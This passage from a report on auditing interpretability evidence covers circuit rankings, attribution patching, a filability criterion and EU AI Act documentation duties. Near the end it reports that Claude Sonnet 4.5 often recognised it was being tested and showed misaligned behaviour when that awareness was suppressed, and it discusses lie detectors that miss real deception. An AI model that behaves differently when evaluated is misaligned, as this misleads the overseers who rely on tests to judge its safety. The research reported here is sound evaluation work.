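1. List the analytic choices and the options for each that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for every option.
2. Publish the code that turns a circuit into a claim. It must always give the same claim for the same circuit, which rules out a language model.
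3. Run all the specifications, then calculate the flip rate and the share of the most common claim, $\pi^*$.
4. Choose a tolerance $\alpha$ and call the claim filable if $\pi^* \geq 1-\alpha$.
5. Report both numbers, the share of failed specifications for each option, and separate results for any groups that the totals combine.

At a tolerance of 5%, at least 95% of the specifications must give the same claim. Even then, two randomly chosen specifications could disagree almost 10% of the time, because only one of them has to be an exception. The most common IOI claim holds in only 41.1% of specifications, so it would need a tolerance of 58.9%, which no regulator is likely to accept.

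The test is attractive because the regulator doesn't have to decide which analytic choice is right. The company only has to disclose the options and show how many of them support its claim. The researcher argues that calculating the result takes little computation compared with searching for the circuits, although the company still has to run that search many times.

The company can skew these shares because it draws up the list. Suppose one output measure always gives "late" and another always gives "early", so each claim has half the specifications. Adding nine slight variations of the first measure raises the share for "late" to 10 out of 11, or 91%. The company could cite a source for every variation, so someone independent needs to check which options are on the list and whether some are near-copies of others.

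A company could also pass by making its claim vaguer. "The behaviour depends on several attention heads" would hold under almost any settings, but a regulator would learn very little from it. The formula tests the most common claim, so the regulator also has to check that the company filed that claim.

Most importantly, a claim can pass the audit and still be empty. An analyst who decided in advance to accept only circuits of 10,000 connections would have passed at any tolerance, since all 2,067 circuits of that size led to the same claim. But random circuits of that size also always agree with one another. The criterion would be more convincing if it required a comparison with random circuits, which the experiment already includes. Lan and colleagues, who want the field to develop shared auditing guidelines, warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

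Failing this test is more informative than passing it for a circuit-based claim. If many defensible analyses contradict the claim, the company can't present it as settled, whichever analysis turns out to be best.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act doesn't require anyone to find a circuit or rank components, but the experiment shows what could happen if a company used such evidence to support its documentation.

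According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market, it must draw up technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must keep that documentation up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

The minimum contents appear on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. The parts closest to interpretability ask for:

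- the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters";
- an assessment of human oversight, including technical measures that help the organisations using the system to interpret its outputs;
- the system's capabilities and limitations, its accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant for, and the unintended outcomes and risks that the provider can foresee.

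A company might want to use a component ranking for the first of these, but the annex lists this information under the system's design specifications and names no interpretability method. A provider can describe a system's general logic without claiming to know which heads produce a given answer. Much of the rest, such as accuracy for specific groups, requires testing what the system does.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, individuals have a separate right to ask the organisation that made a decision about them for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health,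 safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions.

This is a right to learn how the organisation used the system and what the decision was based on. A list of attention heads would probably be little help to someone who was refused a loan. But if the organisation included a claim about the model's internal workings, the person could not know that another defensible analysis might have contradicted it.

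The documentation duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I. The postponement doesn't name Article 86, which is in another chapter of the Act. But the regulation also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is less clear what the right in Article 86 means in practice before those rules apply.

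Glassbox, an open-source toolkit, already drafts all nine sections of Annex IV documentation and can use circuit analysis in them. In its IOI example, it gives a circuit a score of 0.80 for being sufficient to produce the answer. That score is a gradient estimate, and the exact value is about 1 according to the toolkit's documentation. The documentation also states that the toolkit's explainability grades are based on a single test prompt and have no official status, and that its output doesn't guarantee compliance.

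Glassbox can also rescore a circuit under four kinds of corruption, and it labels the circuit robust if every score is within 0.10 of the average. This is a useful check on the score, but it starts from a circuit the toolkit has already found, so it can't show whether other settings would have produced a different circuit and a different statement.

The EU's standards bodies also have not settled what good evidence would look like. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then. The rest were still in development.

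## How should an audit treat the disagreement?

Auditors have no official standard to follow when two methods rank a model's components differently. Data scientists have faced a similar problem for years with feature attributions, which score a model's inputs (such as a defendant's age) instead of its internal parts. Many of them resolved the disagreements by habit or intuition, which is a good reason for auditors to choose a procedure before they see any rankings.

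### How practitioners chose between explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found the methods disagreed. They cared most about which five to ten features ranked highest. All but one said the scores were not comparable between methods.

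In a separate online study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for a model that predicts whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. When they saw a disagreement, they said which explanation they would rely on and why. In about a third of the reasons, they said one method was better in itself, because of its theory or because its paper was newer. In another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition.

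Using intuition to choose between conflicting explanations is risky in an audit. If a model relies on a defendant's race and only one method detects this, an auditor who expects the model to be sensible may reject the explanation that reveals the fault.

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses described an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. Only 14 participants had encountered the problem in their own work, and the figure comes from them. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method and two used a measure such as fidelity to the model. The study is good evidence that the problem was common and unsolved, but the percentage is very uncertain.

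One later response was to train the model so that different attribution methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this and lets the developer control how much they agree. This is little help to an auditor examining a finished model. Agreement trained into a model is also weak evidence that the explanations are right.

### Start from the decision

An auditor should first write down what someone will do with the ranking, because this determines which effect to measure. In the toy model, $M = 3\cdot\min(a+b,\,1) + c + d$ falls from 6 on the clean input to 2 on the corrupted one, so the behaviour is worth 4 points. The right components depend on the decision:

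| Decision | What to measure | Answer in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the behaviour | Points lost when a set of components takes corrupted values | A and B together lose 3, and adding D loses all 4 |
| Monitor it | How well an activation tells the two inputs apart | A, B or D alone is enough |
| Explain it | Each component's share of the 4 points, and how components interact | A and B get 1.5 each and D gets 1, but either A or B can supply the full 3 |

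Suppose an auditor wants to remove the behaviour and relies on noising scores. D scores 1 and the other components score 0, so the auditor removes D, which lowers the behaviour's score by 1 of its 4 points. Removing A and B together would have lowered it by 3. The noising scores are correct, but they measure the effect of changing one component, and the auditor needed to know the effect of changing several at once.

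For removal, an audit should test components with the intervention engineers will use. If they plan to zero some heads in the deployed model, zero ablation is the right measure, and any disruption it causes should count. For monitoring, a component doesn't have to affect the output. Component A in the toy model is a perfect monitor even though its noising score is 0.

Research on language models gives similar reasons for caution. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the best layers for changing a fact can be ones that causal tests don't identify. It also notes that a successful edit at the suggested location doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best one available.

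### Screen cheaply, then patch what is in doubt

If a model is small, an auditor can patch every component exactly. Otherwise, the auditor can score every component with attribution patching, then run exact patches on the doubtful cases. Zhang and Wang's version, Screen–Flag–Fix, corrects only the estimates that their reliability score flags. Exact patches are a better final check where the auditor has enough compute to run them.

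The auditor should first run exact patches on components near the cut-off and on any whose score changes when the slope comes from the other run. In the toy model, the scores of A and B change in this way. If exact patches confirm that a component matters for denoising but not for noising, as they do for A and B, the auditor should test it together with its possible substitutes.

In an example with GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues, who developed Guided-AP, found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error. The estimates for those components tended to be wrong on new prompts too, so an auditor can use the first prompts to decide which components to check later. That choice should depend on the size of the errors, ignoring their sign, because errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. If the estimate for a component is 1 too high on half the prompts and 1 too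 low on the rest, its average error is 0 even though it is wrong every time.

The auditor should also patch a random sample of low-ranked components, since checking only those near the top can't reveal an important component that the screen missed. If 60 random patches show no large effect, we can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the low-ranked components have one. In a model with 5,000 heads, that could still be nearly 250 heads. A claim that no other head matters would need a much larger sample.

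### Vary the remaining choices

Once the target is fixed, the auditor repeats the analysis with other defensible settings, such as different prompt templates, cut-offs and output measures. The auditor should not vary any setting that the decision has already fixed, and should keep noising and denoising results in separate groups because they measure different things.

Testing several versions of an intervention can weaken a result that looked secure. Li and colleagues required their heads in Pythia-410M to remove at least 85% of an effect and recover at least 70% of it. When they tried eight versions of the intervention on prompts with shuffled symbols, the lowest results were 71% removed and 68% recovered. The heads still mattered in every version, but an auditor could no longer say that they met both thresholds in all of them.

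The auditor can then group components by how often they rank in the top ten. One reasonable rule is to put a component in a stable core if it makes the top ten in at least 90% of analyses, and in a contested set if it does so in 10% or more but less than 90%. The auditor also gives each component a rank interval, so that readers can tell a head that is always near tenth place from one that moves between first and fiftieth.

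There is some evidence that keeping the consistent parts helps. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, resampled prompts to find connections with consistent scores. Resampling, together with two changes to how they selected connections, gave more faithful circuits on several MIB tasks.

The 90% rule is arbitrary, so the report should show how the core changes under other rules. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* varied the share of prompts on which a component must rank highly. Raising that share from half to all made most EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks about three times smaller. For neurons, raising it from half to three quarters made circuits five to ten times smaller.

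Another auditor needs the exact settings to repeat the audit. The toolkit from Seth and colleagues saves the model, task, search method and configuration in the same file as the scores. It also includes several kinds of search, which makes it easier to check one against another.

### Test the set together

A ranking can be very stable and still be wrong. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row produces one number in a layer's output. They zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked as least important in LLaMA-3.1-8B, then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly.

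| Ranking method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 text samples | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda (weight size times input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.913 | 830 |

Removing the lowest-ranked rows damaged the model far more under the two most stable rankings than under any other. Wanda gave almost the same order from 8 samples as from 128, but it ranked many essential rows among the lowest. An auditor who chose by stability alone would have picked the worst ranking in the table.

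The auditor therefore has to ablate the chosen components together and compare the damage with the damage from ablating random sets. In the toy model, corrupting A and B together loses 3 points, while the other five pairs lose 0.6 on average and 1 at most. The auditor should test contested components as well as the stable core. Repeated noising would always rank D first, so a test of the core alone would never include A and B.

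Single scores can still help to choose which sets to test. Across 500 sets of heads for each symbol arrangement, Li and colleagues found that a set's total attribution score correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of ablating it. But a larger set is not always better, since adding one more head lowered the set's score on their combined measure of removal and recovery in 17 to 31% of the cases they checked.

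The random sets should match the chosen set in size and in how many components come from each layer. Eswar and colleagues did this when they made LLaMA-3.1-8B refuse more harmful requests by zeroing rows that favoured compliance. The model refused 93% of crime-related requests after they zeroed the rows that LRP selected, and 26% on average after they zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. LRP had found particular rows that mattered, as well as the right layers.

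The comparison used only three random sets for each type of request. The selected rows beat all three for each of the five types, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but an auditor testing a single behaviour would need many more random sets.

The auditor also has to measure what else the intervention damages. The edits for hate and crime lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a school math test, by 22 to 34 percentage points. Wrongful refusals on a hard set of harmless requests that look harmful rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Reporting only the 93% would have made the edit look much better than it was.

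### Say whether the conclusion survives

Before running the analyses, the auditor should write the expected conclusion as a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "corrupting these heads removes at least half of the effect". The auditor can then report the share of analyses in which the claim holds, and should also report whether it would hold for random sets of heads.

A conclusion can hold even when attribution methods select different components. Makou and colleagues repeated their study of word copying with EAP and EAP-IG and got largely different connections from those that ACDC had found. At the size of the ACDC circuits, the EAP-IG circuits reached 2 to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, compared with 79 to 99% for ACDC. Circuits this inaccurate are weak evidence about specialisation. However, larger circuits found by the gradient methods also showed no consistent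 specialisation for rare or common words. Changing the method therefore changed the list of connections but not the conclusion that the model copies both kinds of word in the same way.

For the toy model, the auditor could report that A and B together account for 3 of the 4 points, that D accounts for the other 1, and that removing A or B alone does nothing. This is more useful than any of the 13 rankings because an engineer can see from it which sets to remove and what effect to expect.

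### Match the response to the cause

More computation helps with some disagreements and is wasted on others.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Exact patches for the same effect give a different order | Use the exact patches |
| Sampling noise | New prompts change the order as much as a new method does | Add prompts, including new templates |
| Different target quantities | Exact scores still disagree when there are plenty of prompts | Choose the question that fits the decision |
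| Non-uniqueness | Different sets pass the same joint test | Make a weaker claim |

Sampling noise can even change the sign of a score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that some connections had positive EAP-IG scores in one sample of prompts and negative scores in another. If the gap between two heads' scores shrinks towards zero as the auditor adds prompts, the heads probably matter about equally, and the auditor should report a tie.

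Testing more prompts can't settle a choice between substitutes such as A and B. Eswar and colleagues found similar redundancy for refusal. The top 1% of rows ranked by LRP and by integrated gradients had a Jaccard index of only 0.03 to 0.06, yet editing either set made the models refuse more. Eswar and colleagues therefore describe each edit as one of many that would work, and don't claim to have found the mechanism of refusal. An auditor with similar results can say that changing these rows produces the effect, but not that these rows are where the model computes the decision to refuse.

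### Why not average the rankings?

Averaging looks like a fair compromise, and it can work when every method estimates the same effect and their errors are unrelated. It fails when the methods measure different things. These are the ranks from three methods in the toy model, with tied components sharing the average of their places:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 2 |
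| Noising | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Denoising | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Average rank | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2 |

D ranks first, although A and B together are worth three times as much. C ties with A and B, although it contributes nothing to the difference between the inputs. An auditor who removed the top two components would pick D and one of A, B and C, and the model would lose only 1 of its 4 points in every case.

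Averaging the ranks also hides the evidence that A and B are substitutes, because it gives them the same middling rank as C. Averaging the scores instead, as Shapley values do, would hide it too.

Plain averaging of similar methods did not dependably improve results even in the MIB competition, which provides the best case for averaging. The winning entry, described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged three versions of EAP that all estimate the effect of patching a connection. On the private test set, this raised CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve, for IOI in both models. But it lowered CPR from 1.15 to 0.79 on multiple-choice questions, and the overall average stayed at 1.59. The overall average rose to 1.83 only when the team added a method that learns which connections to keep, and that method scored 1.75 by itself.

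Eswar and colleagues got better results by averaging the ranks from LRP and integrated gradients. Zeroing the 30% of rows with the lowest average ranks in LLaMA-3.1-8B gave a perplexity of 66, compared with 830 for LRP alone and 98 for integrated gradients alone. But averaging LRP with a randomly shuffled copy of the integrated gradients ranking gave 119, so most of the improvement over LRP didn't require any information from integrated gradients. Zeroing only the rows that both methods ranked in their bottom 30% gave 11, though probably in part because it zeroed fewer rows.

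An auditor can average repeated estimates of the same effect, preferably after checking some of them against exact calculations, but should report results for different effects in separate columns.

### Standardise one method, or report them all?

A standard method would make audits easier to compare and stop companies from choosing whichever method gives the most convenient answer. But a poor standard would make the same mistake more common. For example, if noising were the standard, every auditor of the toy model would agree on removing D.

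Standardising a single setting may not bring much agreement. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) describes an experiment with 15,840 analyses of the IOI task, in which fixing the output measure helped only a little and fixing any one of the other six choices helped even less. An audit could also standardise the wrong setting if it chose the one with the most effect on circuit size. The combination of replacement value and corrupted prompt explained 79% of the variation in circuit size, while the output measure explained less than 1%, yet the output measure had the largest effect on the claims.

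A better standard would specify the procedure and let the measurement depend on the decision. Lan and colleagues propose guidelines that set minimum requirements, leave other choices open and change as the field learns more. They cite a biology standard that specifies what researchers must report about microarray experiments so that others can interpret and repeat them. For component rankings, the minimum could be to report the target, the settings, a comparison with random sets and any negative results.

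Mahale prefers to report the whole grid of analyses and apply the filability criterion to it. This makes selective reporting harder, but the result still depends on which analyses the grid includes. Of the 13 sets of scores for the toy model, six rank A and B first and four rank D first, so adding three more versions of noising would put D ahead.

The grid is much more useful when it shows which choices determine the result. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which uses AI agents to reanalyse published research, does this with specification curves. Each curve plots the results of all the analyses, and a chart underneath shows which option each analysis used for the three choices that most often overturned the published finding. An auditor could draw a separate curve for each target. If every "early layers" result came from one output measure, readers would see that the disagreement was about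 the choice of measure.

### Is success on the practical task enough?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that researchers should judge methods by their results on concrete tasks that stand in for the real goal, and should try the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of existing tests, partly because it could often tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They only partly understood the model, but that was enough to show that the original result was misleading.

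On this view, two auditors with different rankings could test whose components fix the fault. This is a sensible way to settle a dispute about removal, but successfully changing a model's behaviour is poor evidence of where that behaviour is located.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines a method that makes Alpaca-7B more truthful by editing the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. The method's edits worked much better on these heads than on random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often worked just as well. Five of the 24 random heads they tested individually also worked as well as the larger sets.

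The comparison with random heads failed because the original edits used the same activation statistics as the head selection, which put the random heads at a disadvantage. Ablation is less prone to this problem, since it can't train a new behaviour into a head. Auditors should still be wary whenever the same data are used to choose the components and design the intervention.

A practical task can also become a poor measure of the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind team's proposal, supports the general approach but warns that the more researchers optimise for a stand-in task, the less it may track that goal. The DeepMind team makes the same point with the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly writes that it should lie. The detector could pass every test and still miss real deception. The team proposes to keep looking for ways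 the task and the goal could differ, for example by testing on different data.

The team also accepts tasks that test understanding, such as predicting what an intervention will do, so an auditor can apply the pragmatic view to explanations. If only D mattered, corrupting A and B would change nothing, but the model loses 3 points. For removal, success on new prompts with little damage elsewhere is enough. For an explanation, the auditor should also require correct predictions about interventions that were not used to find the components.

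### A model statement

An audit report could put its conclusion like this (the figures are invented):

> We wanted to find which attention heads the developer can disable to stop the model approving invalid refund requests. We measured the fall in logit difference when heads took their values from matched valid requests, which is also how the developer would disable them. We patched all 144 heads exactly, and ranked them using every combination of three output measures, four kinds of matched prompt and four samples of templates, giving 48 rankings. Heads 7.2 and 8.5 were in the top ten in at least 90% of rankings, with rank intervals of 1–3 and 2–6. Heads 6.4, 9.1 and 10.3 were contested, with intervals of 4–19, 5–31 and 7–40. On new prompts, disabling all five heads removed 71% of the effect, while none of 200 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed more than 15%.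 Accuracy on other customer requests fell by 1 percentage point. Disabling the five heads removed at least half of the effect in 45 of the 48 analyses, and the three exceptions all used the same kind of matched prompt. A second set with no heads in common removed 64%, so we do not claim that these five heads are the only cause of the fault.

If the claim held in only 20 of the 48 analyses, the auditor should say that the evidence doesn't support a conclusion about these heads and name the settings that changed the result. The developer could still use the ranking to choose the next experiment, but shouldn't rely on it to disable the heads in a deployed model.
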